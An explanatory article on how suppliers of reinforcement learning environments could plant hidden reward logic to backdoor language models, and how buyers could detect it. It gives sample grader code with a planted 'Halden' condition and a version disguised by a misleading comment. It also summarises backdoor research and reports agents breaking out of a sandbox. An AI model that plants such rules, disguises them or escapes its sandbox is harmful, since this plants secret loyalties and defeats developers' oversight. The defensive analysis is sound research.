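# Detecting deliberately planted reward logic in purchased training environments and graders

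## What does a developer buy from an environment supplier, and who decides the reward?

AI developers train language models in reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated task settings such as a code repository with a bug or a copy of an office program. The model acts in the setting, and a program, a marking scheme or another model scores the result. The scoring part is the grader, which research papers often call a verifier. Developers build some environments themselves and buy others from specialist suppliers, often with the grader included. The score steers the training, so whoever writes the grader influences what the model learns. Someone at the supplier could use that influence to reward a behaviour the buyer never ordered. How much damage this could do, and how easily a buyer could find the planted reward, depends on how a score changes a model and on what the supplier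 hands over.

### From task to update

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of it. Reinforcement learning comes later. The developer gives the model a task, such as fixing a bug in a repository. The model reads files, edits them, runs commands and eventually stops. One complete attempt is called a rollout. The grader turns the attempt into a number, the reward, which is often just 1 for success and 0 for failure. When the check is automatic, such as running unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should) or comparing the result with a known answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The training program then updates the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A training run repeats this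 cycle many thousands of times.

A common recipe for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group. If attempt *i* earned the reward *r_i*, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

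where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Leaving aside two devices that keep any single step small, the parameters θ then move in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here π_θ(y_i | x) is the probability that the model produces attempt *y_i* on task *x*. A positive advantage makes the attempt more probable, and a negative advantage makes it less probable.

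Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts on a coding task, two pass the tests and six fail. With a correct grader, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. If the grader mistakenly scores one of the six failures as a pass, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484, which changes every advantage in the group.

| Rollouts | Honest grader | Grader that pays one failure |
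|---|---|---|
| Two that pass the tests | reward 1, advantage +1.73 | reward 1, advantage +1.29 |
| One that fails, which the faulty grader pays | reward 0, advantage −0.58 | reward 1, advantage +1.29 |
| Five others that fail | reward 0, advantage −0.58 | reward 0, advantage −0.77 |

The failing answer that was rewarded is now pushed up instead of down. It gets the same upward push as each of the two working answers, whose own push has shrunk by a quarter, so a third of the group's upward push goes to code that does not work.

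The effect is worse on hard tasks. If all eight attempts fail, a grader without planted logic gives each a zero, and GRPO gets no training signal from the group because the rewards are equal. If planted logic rewards one of the failures, that attempt's advantage is +2.65, against −0.38 for each of the other seven, so the task reinforces only a wrong answer. On an easy task with seven right answers and one wrong one, a grader without planted logic would give the wrong answer an advantage of −2.65, which strongly discourages it. If planted logic rewards that answer too, all eight rewards are equal and training doesn't correct the error.

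One group of attempts changes a large model very little. A larger change takes repeated updates in the same direction, so the model must sometimes try the rewarded behaviour, because a grader cannot reward something that never occurs. The model doesn't have to try it very often. If the behaviour appears in 5% of attempts, about a third of all groups of eight contain at least one instance (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34), and each reward makes the behaviour slightly more likely.

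### What the supplier delivers

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology that published an investigation of the trade in November 2026, explains the product using the example of slide decks. A developer that wants its model to make better slides may order a clone of PowerPoint for the model to practise in, along with a rubric, a list of criteria for marking the decks. Suppliers often hire consultants and designers to write the rubric. For coding, suppliers spend heavily on companies' code repositories, which are valuable for their history of bugs and fixes. The model gets the code as it stood before a fix, and the engineers' fix can serve as the reference solution, a known correct answer, which coding benchmarks call the gold patch.

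A full delivery therefore contains the text of the tasks, the simulated software, the tests or rubric, the reference solutions, and the code that turns all this into a reward. Suppliers advertise the reward code. In a May 2026 press release, the security company Bugcrowd (2026) offered AI developers hundreds of thousands of environments made from real vulnerabilities in open-source software. Its chief AI and science officer listed "graders, and reward structures" among the things the company had spent years building.

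The developer chooses which tasks go into the training mix and how often the model sees them, and it may rewrite or overrule a grader. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning, which recommend that AI agents and people review training datasets and that developers tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. But a developer can only tune a grader whose code it can open. If it uses the supplier's grader unchanged, the supplier's code decides each reward. Environments are on sale by the hundred thousand, so it seems unlikely that anyone reads every one.

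How much the buyer could read if it tried depends on the form of delivery.

| Form | What the buyer can read | What the buyer can run | Can the supplier change it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Tests, rubric and scoring code | Any input, on the buyer's own machines | No, if the buyer keeps a fixed copy |
| Sealed container | Task text, and whatever unpacks into readable files | Any input, as often as the buyer likes, with files and network under watch | No, for a fixed copy without network access |
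| Grader on the supplier's servers | Task text, and the scores that come back | Only what the supplier's service accepts | Yes, at any time |

A container is a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Containers are "sealed" to different degrees. Ordinary tools can unpack most of them, and any scripts inside are readable, but compiled or deliberately scrambled code is much harder to read.

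A hosted grader is the hardest kind to inspect. The developer sends each attempt over the network and receives only a number. The supplier sees everything it is sent, including test inputs, and could score an audit by one rule and a training run by another. It also collects a large number of the developer's unreleased model outputs, which is reason enough for the developer to dislike the arrangement even if it trusts the scores.

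A buyer who has the source code may still not know what the grader will reward. When a language model does the grading, the verdicts depend on the model as well as the rubric, so the buyer can't predict them from the rubric alone. If the supplier also provides the model, the parts of the grader that the buyer can read may matter less than the model.

### Does offline training rule out hosted graders?

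On 23 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The change is relevant to the hosted form, although the company made it for other reasons. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out of their sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's summary of the change, which describes an "offline world" in which models browse a cached copy of the web.

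A training program can call a hosted grader from outside the sandbox after an attempt ends, so these calls could continue if only the sandboxes were offline. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the perimeter cuts the entire computing cluster off from the internet. The training program could then reach a supplier's server only if OpenAI made an exception.

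Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) notes that the system is not fully isolated from outside networks, because running and monitoring experiments requires some connections. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI kept a few connections for metrics, logging and authentication after the July incident, and that its own agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services when directed to attack them. A permanent connection to a supplier's scoring server would expose the system in the same way.

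Graders for OpenAI's frontier runs therefore probably have to run inside the perimeter. There is a precedent for hosting outside software this way, since OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident mentions that it ran Artifactory, another company's package manager, on its own machines. This is an inference from the network design, though. OpenAI could still export finished attempts in batches and have them scored elsewhere, and the policy covers only OpenAI's frontier training. Running a grader inside the perimeter also doesn't give the buyer access to its code. A sealed container satisfies the policy as well as source code does, and a rule planted inside it would work without an internet connection. The arrangement does prevent the supplier from altering or monitoring the grader remotely.

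### The market in late 2026

Published revenue figures mostly cover all data services, of which environments are one. Mercor, a San Francisco company that began in 2023 with hiring software, is among the largest suppliers. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from foundation model developers, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In July Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs reinforcement learning environments.

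Mercor's rivals include Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Handshake and Micro1. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, put annualised gross revenue in the summer of 2026 at $2 billion for Mercor, over $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for Micro1, whose figure had been $100 million eight months earlier. These firms pay much of their gross revenue to the experts they hire. *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, in Forbes BiH, reports that Surge AI's valuation is at least $25 billion.

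Counts of environments are less informative than sums of money because what counts as one environment varies so much. Bugcrowd's hundreds of thousands all come from existing open-source flaws. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Mercor had specialists prepare just 1,928 tasks to train a large open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Mercor says the model's first-try success rate on a separate set of 480 problems rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Mercor was measuring its own product, but if the result is roughly right, fewer than two thousand tasks can noticeably change a very large model, and a buyer shouldn't dismiss a few hundred bad ones as too few to matter.

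Suppliers like to sell the same product to more than one customer because each additional sale costs them almost nothing. Inc. Russia reports gross margins of 80–90% on such off-the-shelf data at Micro1. Environments also lose value as models improve, which gives suppliers a reason to sell them widely and soon. According to ChinaTalk, laboratories may pay four or five times as much for exclusive access. Some Chinese laboratories reportedly seek out environments that OpenAI and Anthropic have bought, because those have already been debugged. Resale means that a grader with a planted rule may affect several developers' models at once, but it could also help buyers find the rule, since two customers with supposedly identical products could compare their copies.

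Suppliers and developers can be in countries with tense relations. On 11 November 2026 ChinaTalk named nine American data companies in connection with work for Chinese laboratories, and said that data it had seen showed Mercor selling software-engineering environments to Alibaba. The figure usually quoted with this story, $500 million a year, comes from an earlier Forbes report. It covers what the six largest Chinese laboratories spend on all services from American data-labelling firms, and is based on the accounts of two entrepreneurs who said they heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes points out that nobody has given a separate figure for environments, and that ChinaTalk's list does not show that all nine companies sold environments.

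Some firms depend on Chinese customers much more than others. Forbes put these customers' share of Mercor's revenue at 2% in the second quarter of 2026, while AfterQuery reportedly gets half of its $100 million in annual revenue from China. According to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and win more clients there, including Chinese model developers. The founders of Micro1 and Scale AI have attacked Mercor over its sales to China, and Mercor's head denies that the company helps anyone copy American models, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*.

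This trade also creates a problem that has had much less attention than the dispute over who gets the data. An American company that supplies a Chinese laboratory can influence that laboratory's models, and an intelligence service might want to exploit that. Conversely, Chinese customers or their government could pressure a supplier that depends on Chinese revenue and also serves American laboratories.

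### Planted rules and who might write them

A planted rule is reward logic that someone deliberately inserts, without disclosing it, to train in a behaviour the buyer did not ask for. If the supplier discloses that its rubric favours a certain coding style, that preference is not a planted rule, because the buyer can accept or reject it. A test suite that passes broken code because its author was tired has an accidental defect. Such defects are common, and ChinaTalk mentions rubrics that reward incorrect behaviour among the usual faults of a new environment.

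An answer that earns a reward without doing the task is an accepted error, and GRPO computes its advantage the same way whether the cause is planted logic or a bug. A plant differs from a bug in that someone intended it and profits from it, but neither fact appears in the reward.

A planted rule can also work without rewarding wrong answers. Suppose all eight attempts in a group pass the tests, and the grader gives 1.0 to the four that use a favoured product and 0.9 to the four that don't. The mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the second four had failed and scored 0. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation within the group, a small bias among correct answers produces the same advantages as a large one. A buyer who checks only for rewarded wrong answers would miss this bias.

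Several kinds of people could write such a rule, with different reach and different reasons.

The supplier as a company has the widest access. It could steer models towards its own products or a partner's. Some suppliers also sell evaluations, and they could reward habits that score well on their own tests to make their environments look more effective than they are. A government might also pressure a supplier to plant reward logic. The deterrent is the business a supplier would lose if it were discovered, which is nearly all of it for a firm that gets nine tenths of its revenue from model developers.

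An employee has less to lose. One engineer may write the scoring code behind thousands of tasks, and could be motivated by a bribe, a political cause or a grudge. There are more subcontractors, but each affects fewer tasks. According to figures reported by 茄子, Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to the outside experts who do the work. A lawyer or programmer on a short contract might write the rubrics for a few dozen tasks and never touch the scoring code, but those rubrics would still be enough to favour one product in a narrow field.

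An intruder might also tamper with a supplier's code. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed on 30 March 2026 to have taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, allegedly including source code, and that Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days. Stealing files is different from changing them unnoticed, but a supplier whose source code an outsider can copy should worry about whether an outsider could edit it too. An intruder who could do so would have the supplier's access to its customers' training runs, but not the supplier's reasons for restraint.

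The last candidate is an AI system. ChinaTalk expects developers to use models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make simple environments once the purchased ones have aged, and suppliers have the same tools. A model that acquired a preference in training could write it into the graders it produces without anyone at the supplier knowing. The preference would be there on purpose only if somebody had put it in the model, but the buyer has the same problem either way.

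The most serious goal any of them could have is to plant a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses the term for a model whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal may be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or another powerful actor. A loyalty can be narrow, with the model taking a single fixed action in response to a single cue, or broad, with the model looking for any chance to serve the principal. According to the paper, researchers can already train open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone may download) to have secret loyalties that escape audits conducted from the outside. That claim is about training in general, not purchased graders in particular.

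### The Halden example

Suppose a supplier sells a developer 10,000 coding tasks. Of these, 200 mention Halden, an invented software firm: the repository belongs to a Halden customer, perhaps, or the request refers to a Halden data format. For 9,800 tasks the grader does what the contract promises and pays 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. In the 200 it also pays for any answer that uses Halden's library, even if the tests fail. Written as plainly as possible, the whole grader is

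```
def grade(task, answer):
    if tests_pass(task, answer):
        return 1
    if "Halden" in task.text and uses_halden_library(answer):
        return 1
    return 0
```

The second condition is the planted rule. Its trigger, the feature of a task that activates it, is the name Halden. Its implant, the behaviour a model may learn from it, is a habit of using Halden's library when the name comes up, whether or not the library solves the problem. If Halden or someone acting for it is responsible for the rule, this habit would be a narrow secret loyalty, as defined above, with Halden as its principal.

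The rule applies to 2% of the tasks. With eight rollouts per task, one pass through the package produces 80,000 attempts, 1,600 of them on Halden tasks. The rule has an effect only if the model sometimes uses Halden's library, and it will, because the library is an obvious thing to try when a request names Halden. The rule has the most influence on the hardest tasks, because when no attempt in a group passes the tests, only attempts that import the library can receive any reward.

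Halden might want this to increase sales. A worse possibility is that whoever controls the library also controls code that runs on the machines of everyone who accepts the model's suggestion, and can change that code in a later version, long after training ends.

The developer's dashboards would probably look normal. The planted rule doesn't affect the scores on 9,800 of the tasks. On the other 200, the success rate rises, perhaps a little faster than elsewhere, because the grader that contains the rule also calculates that rate.

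## Has anyone shown that a planted reward changes what a model does?

The research literature does not appear to contain a documented case of a supplier planting reward logic in an environment it sold. A case could have surfaced in the press or in a contract dispute without reaching a paper, and a buyer who found a planted rule would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. The nearest public example, mentioned in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, is a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. No public evidence links that behavior to a planted reward, whether purchased or not.

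Experiments are easier to find. Researchers call this kind of interference a backdoor attack. Someone tampers with training so that the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, then does what the attacker wants. For the attack to succeed, the model must respond to the trigger reliably. It must also do its ordinary work about as well as before, or the buyer will notice. Researchers usually measure reliability by the attack success rate, the share of triggered situations in which the model does what the attacker wants.

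### Rewards outside the normal range

The older experiments used programs that play Atari games or steer simulated cars. Early attackers gave the agent a fixed bonus for the desired action whenever the trigger was in view, and a penalty for any other action. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, proved that a fixed bonus cannot always work. An agent in a game collects rewards over many steps, so a bad move can reduce its later rewards by more than the bonus adds. In other games the bonus distorts ordinary behaviour, because the agent takes a longer route to collect more bonuses.

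Their attack, also called SleeperNets, calculates the payment instead. In a triggered situation the agent receives approximately

$$R' = \mathbb{1}[a = a^{+}] - \gamma V(s')$$

The first term is 1 if the agent's action *a* is the attacker's target action *a⁺*, and 0 otherwise. V(s′) is the total reward the agent can expect from the next situation onwards, and γ, a number just below 1, discounts later rewards. Subtracting the expected future reward cancels its effect, so only the attacker's 1 affects the agent's choice. A matching correction to the previous step's reward preserves the agent's ordinary behaviour.

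SleeperNets reached a 100% success rate in all six environments, which included a driving task and a bitcoin trading task. The agents still earned at least 96.5% of what untampered agents earned. In the trading task, the attacker eventually needed to alter only 0.0006% of time steps. However, the attacker had to get into the victim's training process, read each completed episode, and rewrite observations and rewards before the update. A supplier's grader already has a limited version of this access, because it reads and scores every attempt.

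The planted rewards could grow very large, which would have made them easy for an inspector to find. Rathbun and colleagues conceded that a victim who looked for outliers might spot them. A year later, in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) showed that SleeperNets and an older attack produced rewards as high as +6 and as low as −5 in the Atari game Q\*bert, where rewards normally run from 0 to 1. A rule that flags any reward outside the normal range catches these with no false alarms. Many training programs also clip or rescale rewards, which can defeat such an attack even if no one is looking for it.

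A simple game shows why the limit hurts the attacker. One action ends the game immediately, and the other gives a reward of 1 on every later step, forever. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the second action is worth γ/(1 − γ) = 99, so an attacker who can give a reward of at most 1 cannot make the first action attractive.

Rathbun and colleagues then ran SleeperNets with its rewards limited to the natural range, alongside Q-Incept, a new attack they had designed for that restriction.

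| Environment | Time steps altered | SleeperNets, rewards bounded | Q-Incept, rewards bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 55.6% | 100% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Cyber defence (CAGE-2) | 1% | 0.06% | 93.2% |
| Motorway merging | 10% | 1.5% | 61.6% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 87.0% | 100% |

The older attack still worked in Breakout, where the player can stand still for several steps without penalty, so even a small bonus is enough. Q-Incept overcomes the limit by falsifying the training records so that good results produced by another action appear to come from the target action. Rathbun and colleagues found its rewards indistinguishable from natural ones.

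A range check is easy to run, and a buyer should run one, but passing it proves little, especially for a language model. The limit works in games because the agent has future rewards to lose. A coding rollout usually earns a single reward at the end, so no later rewards can outweigh a planted reward of 1. The Halden grader returns only 0 and 1, so all its rewards would pass a range check. Larger rewards wouldn't help its author either, because when a failed rollout is the only one rewarded in its group, GRPO's rescaling gives it the same advantage whether the reward is 1 or 1,000.

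### A simulator that leaves the reward alone

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that a buyer could not detect by reading the grader. The attacker publishes a simulator for training robots. The buyer writes the reward function and runs it separately, and the attacker can neither see nor change the rewards.

In the attack, called Daze, the simulator occasionally shows the agent a trigger. If the agent takes the attacker's target action, the simulator continues normally. If it does anything else, the simulator ignores its commands for several steps and carries out random actions instead. Random actions do badly at almost any task worth training for, so the agent earns less from the buyer's own reward function when it doesn't take the target action. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, whenever random behaviour is a poor strategy for the task,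 the best policy in the altered simulator always takes the target action when the trigger appears and otherwise does the task as well as possible.

Daze reached success rates between 92% and 99% on three standard simulated robots with triggers in 1% of time steps, and 97.6% or more on four Atari games with triggers in 0.3%. Ordinary performance ranged from 6% below that of an untampered agent on one simulated robot to 11% above on another. The team also loaded the trained policies onto physical machines. A small wheeled robot that normally crossed an intersection safely sped up and crashed when the trigger was present, and a robot waiter turned sharply and dropped the ball it was carrying. These were video demonstrations, with no measured success rate on the hardware.

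Daze would be hard to detect by inspecting the training data. Its disturbances look much like the random changes that robotics engineers often make to a simulator's physics and appearance to make policies more robust. An inspector would also have no clean data for comparison, because all the data comes from the altered simulator. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the buyer can read, though they add that reading it is not infallible.

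The Daze experiments involved only games and robots, but environments for language models are simulators too. Suppose a developer distrusts the Halden supplier's grader and replaces it with its own. The supplier's copy of a programmer's computer could still run smoothly when an answer imports the Halden library and produce odd tool failures when it doesn't. More of the answers that use the library would then pass the tests, and the developer's own grader would reward them. No inspection of the grader could find this manipulation. Whether it would work as well on language models as it does on robots is unknown.

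An attacker can also influence training through other agents in the environment. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes an attack on developers who download trained agents for their own agents to practise against. The downloaded agent only acts in the environment, within the normal rules, but it behaves so that its opponent is rewarded for bad habits. Corrupting 3% of the training data gave the attack a peak success rate above 90% and cut the victim's rewards by 80%. Some environments for language models contain a simulated customer or colleague, often played by another model, and the supplier of that model may be able to mount a similar attack.

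### Two hundred poisoned tasks and an unmodified grader

In *Secretly loyal AIs* (1 November 2025), an essay on how someone could give a model a hidden loyalty, Banerjee named training environments as one possible route but said he wasn't sure how it would work concretely. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, April 2026) described one way.

Their attacker can only add tasks to the training set. The unchanged grader checks whether a maths answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Each poisoned task combines a harmful request with an ordinary problem, so that an attempt that refuses the request also leaves the problem unanswered. The grader therefore fails the refusals and passes some of the attempts that comply, although nothing in its code refers to harm. This is enough because safety training makes harmful answers rare without eliminating them, so a few appear when the model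 makes many attempts, and GRPO reinforces them.

The team added 200 such tasks to sets of about 8,000 maths, 13,000 science or 10,000 coding tasks, so poisoned tasks made up roughly 2% of each set. With eight attempts per task and five passes through the data, the model made 8,000 attempts at poisoned tasks. The team chose the tasks using freely available models, so an attacker needs no access to the buyer's own. The table gives the results for the maths set. Each cell lists the result for the model trained on clean data, then the result for the model trained with the poisoned tasks.

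| Model | Harmful answers with the trigger (%) | Safety score without the trigger (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.5 → 74.4 | 32.5 → 32.1 | 62.1 → 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6 → 67.1 | 33.5 → 33.2 | 64.7 → 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.2 → 64.3 | 37.1 → 36.8 | 68.5 → 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.7 → 73.2 | 28.2 → 27.6 | 21.3 → 21.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 10.7 → 75.7 | 22.6 → 22.1 | 37.9 → 38.1 |

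Science and coding gave similar results, with harmful answers between 60.5% and 76.3% of the time when the trigger was present. The rate was 84.2% for a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 after training on the maths set, and longer reasoning made that model slightly more likely to comply.

In the first column of the table, Guo and colleagues count a success if any of the model's eight attempts at a harmful request is harmful, while the other two columns are averages over attempts. A single answer is therefore harmful less often than 67.1% suggests, though this matters little to an attacker who can retry. On another measure of the 7B model, the average score for harmful behaviour rose from 0.05 to 0.35. The abstract reports an average safety loss of 73%, which is also hard to match to the results. Over all five models and three subjects, the gain relative to clean training averages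 about 54 percentage points, which is still a very large effect.

The effect also comes from the training, not just from the wording of the trigger. On HarmBench, as scored by one automatic judge, the original Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 23% of direct requests, and to 31% with the trigger added. After the poisoned training, the figure with the same trigger was 64.5%. The planted behaviour also extended well beyond maths problems. When the team trained the 3B model on the poisoned tasks alone, it had a success rate of 81.9% on tests of harmful agent actions and malicious code, compared with 21.7% for the original.

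A buyer looking at ordinary measurements would probably have missed all this. Maths accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points. Safety scores without the trigger were low, but they were already low before training, and clean training lowered them more than the poison did. Llama3-8B's score fell from 27.6 to 22.6 after training on clean maths data, and adding the poisoned tasks lowered it by another half a point. The overall reward curve also looked normal. The spread of rewards on the poisoned tasks did shrink during training, but to see this, a buyer would have to know which tasks to plot separately.

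Guo and colleagues tried four defences on the finished 3B model. Two add text to the prompt to encourage refusals, one compares the output with a second model's and replaces suspicious passages, and one briefly retrains the model on 100 clean examples. The attack's success rate fell only from 68.9% to between 56.5% and 61.5%. The last two defences had worked much better on an implant taught by supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, lowering its success rate from 78.8% to 28.5% and 23.5%.

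None of the four examines the training tasks, where this attack is easiest to see. The attack needs long instructions in every poisoned task, and Guo and colleagues accept that this leaves it open to targeted detection even when the attacker disguises the style. A person who opened one of the 200 poisoned tasks would see a maths problem with a request for something dangerous attached, but the hard part is coming across one of them.

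The number of poisoned tasks matters more than their share of the dataset. The attack worked about equally well when the team varied the amount of clean data and kept the number of poisoned tasks constant. They tested this only on modestly sized datasets. If this holds for larger ones, buying another 100,000 good tasks won't weaken an attack that uses 200 bad ones, and it will make the bad ones harder to find.

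### Tampering with the reward itself

None of the language models above learned from a dishonest grader. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO with rule-based rewards as "essentially robust" to the poisoning of preference data, meaning people's recorded judgements of which answer is better. The claim holds for preference data because a program that runs unit tests doesn't use such judgements. But the paper assumes a trusted training pipeline, and a developer who buys the grader can't make that assumption.

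The closest thing to a planted rule in these experiments is a 2024 attack by Rando and Tramèr, which Guo and colleagues ran for comparison. It targets a reward model, a language model that learns from preference data to score answers and then serves as the grader. Guo and colleagues falsified the labels on 5% of the data so that the reward model would favour harmful answers when a trigger was present, then used it to train a second model. The attack worked, but it had the lowest success rate of the three they compared. One plausible reason is that the reward model must first learn the planted preference and then express it strongly enough to change the second model. A condition written in code is not weakened in this way, because it gives the reward every time it is met.

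*Bait* (2026) reports a more direct experiment, in which researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on a reward that favoured harmful behaviour. The reward changed the model's behaviour: in the paper's example, the model refused a question about breaking out of a software container before this training and no longer refused afterwards. But the researchers chose the reward openly, as someone misusing an open model might, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model can learn a hidden habit from a hidden condition in its reward.

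*Hail to the Thief* (2025) provides some evidence that a planted rule rewarding a habit only in correct answers could change what a model does. It covers decentralised training, where outsiders' computers generate some of the attempts. The attackers submit correct solutions with something unwanted inserted, and the model learns the insertion along with the solution because GRPO applies one advantage to every word of the attempt. These attackers supply attempts rather than grade them, but the experiment shows that a model can learn an unwanted habit from correct solutions even when the grader does not single out that habit for reward.

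Later training may not remove an implant. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on records of agents at work, 5% of them poisoned, and then ran GRPO on 200 clean customer-service tasks that contained no trigger. They concluded that a reward for completing the task gives no signal against the implant, as long as the model can misbehave and still complete the task. Clean environments from other suppliers would have the same weakness, because they never contain the trigger and so never penalise the response to it.

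### From these experiments to a purchased grader

A supplier can tamper with the grader, the tasks or the simulator, so a buyer who inspects only the grader leaves the other two unchecked. Guo's attack was in the text of the tasks, and the grader was sound. Daze was in the behaviour of the simulator, which a supplier can tamper with even if the buyer writes the reward function. So somebody has to read the tasks as well as the code, and test whether the simulated software treats different answers alike, for instance by running equivalent solutions with and without the Halden library and comparing every tool response.

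None of these studies put a hidden condition into the program that grades a language model and then measured what the model learned. They also differ from a commercial delivery to a frontier developer in several other ways. The largest model in Guo's main results has 14 billion parameters. The success rate in the Qwen family falls with size, from 74.4% to 67.1% to 64.3%, but three results from one family are too few to extrapolate from. The training sets held about ten thousand tasks in one subject, whereas a developer mixes many suppliers' environments and trains in several stages. The implant was also crude. It helps anyone who knows the trigger, so it is not a secret loyalty to a particular principal. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a follow-up to Banerjee's essay from May 2026, treats the ability to train such a loyalty as a separate condition.

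Other differences make planting a reward easier for a supplier. Guo's attacker needed long, conspicuous instructions because they could not change the grader. Someone who writes the grader can reward the behaviour directly and use an ordinary word such as "Halden" as the trigger, which leaves nothing odd in the task text. Preferring one software library is also a much smaller change than abandoning refusals, and safety training does not oppose it. A planted rule like the Halden one therefore seems likely to work on a model of the size Guo used, and probably on larger ones.

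The missing experiment would not be hard to run. A researcher could train two copies of a 7B model on the same 10,000 coding tasks, one with the Halden grader's second condition on and the other with it off, and count how often each model uses the library.

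## What can be found by reading the grader's code?

A buyer with the source code can look for a planted rule before training anything. The Halden grader as written above would not survive a first reading, because the name of a software firm sits in the middle of the scoring code. A supplier who wanted to hide the rule would write something more like this:

```
def grade(task, answer):
    settings = load("grading.yaml")
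    result = run_tests(task, answer)
    if result.passed:
        return 1
    # Some vendors' test servers are unreliable.
    # Don't punish the model for an outage.
    for vendor in settings.unreliable_vendors:
        if vendor.name in task.text and vendor.library in imports(answer):
            return 1
    return 0
```

The file grading.yaml lists only one vendor, Halden, as unreliable. This version rewards exactly the same answers as the plain version, but the program no longer contains the name, and the comment makes the exception look like a sensible allowance.

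### Working backwards from the reward

The buyer first lists everything that can affect the score the grader returns, then checks whether the task justifies using each item.

| Input | What it does to the reward | Does the task justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | A pass earns 1 | Yes, the contract promises this |
| Task text | Helps decide whether a failed answer earns 1 | No, the tests already express what the task requires |
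| The answer's imports | Help decide whether a failed answer earns 1 | Only if the task demands a particular library |
| grading.yaml | Supplies the names to look for | Unknown until someone opens the file |
| Whatever run_tests reads | Could change the test results | Unknown until someone makes the same list for run_tests |

The next step is data-flow analysis, which traces each input through the program. Security engineers use a form of it called taint analysis, in which a tool marks every value from an untrusted source and everything the program computes from it. In this grader, the task text determines which `return` the program reaches, but the returned values are the constants 0 and 1. A tool that followed only copying and arithmetic would find nothing wrong, so it must also follow conditions.

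Those conditions can be written out in full. Let P mean that the tests pass, T that the task text names a listed vendor, and L that the answer imports that vendor's library. The grader pays 1 when

$$R = P \lor (T \land L)$$

The contract promised R = P. The two differ when

$$R \land \lnot P = \lnot P \land T \land L$$

That expression is the planted rule. If the tests themselves are sound, it covers every accepted error.

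*On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps* (Samhi and Bartel, 2021) automates much the same steps to look for logic bombs in phone software. A logic bomb is code that does harm only under a particular condition. The tool works out what each variable can contain, collects the conditions under which each instruction runs, and simplifies them. For example, an instruction that runs under "p and q, or not-p and q" depends only on q, so a reader can ignore p. The tool then flags any condition that compares a date, a location or a text message with a fixed value and leads to a sensitive operation. In a grader, the sensitive operation is anything that changes the reward, even if only from 0.9 to 1.0.

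The buyer now has one branch that needs a reason. The comment gives one, but the supplier wrote it. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic reviewer of code changes that treats the author's comments, documentation and tests as claims to check against the program. This comment is easy to check. It is false if the tests for the 200 Halden tasks never contact a Halden server. Even if they do, the branch never checks whether an outage happened. A branch that really handled outages would detect the outage and discard the attempt, because an outage is no evidence that the answer was right.

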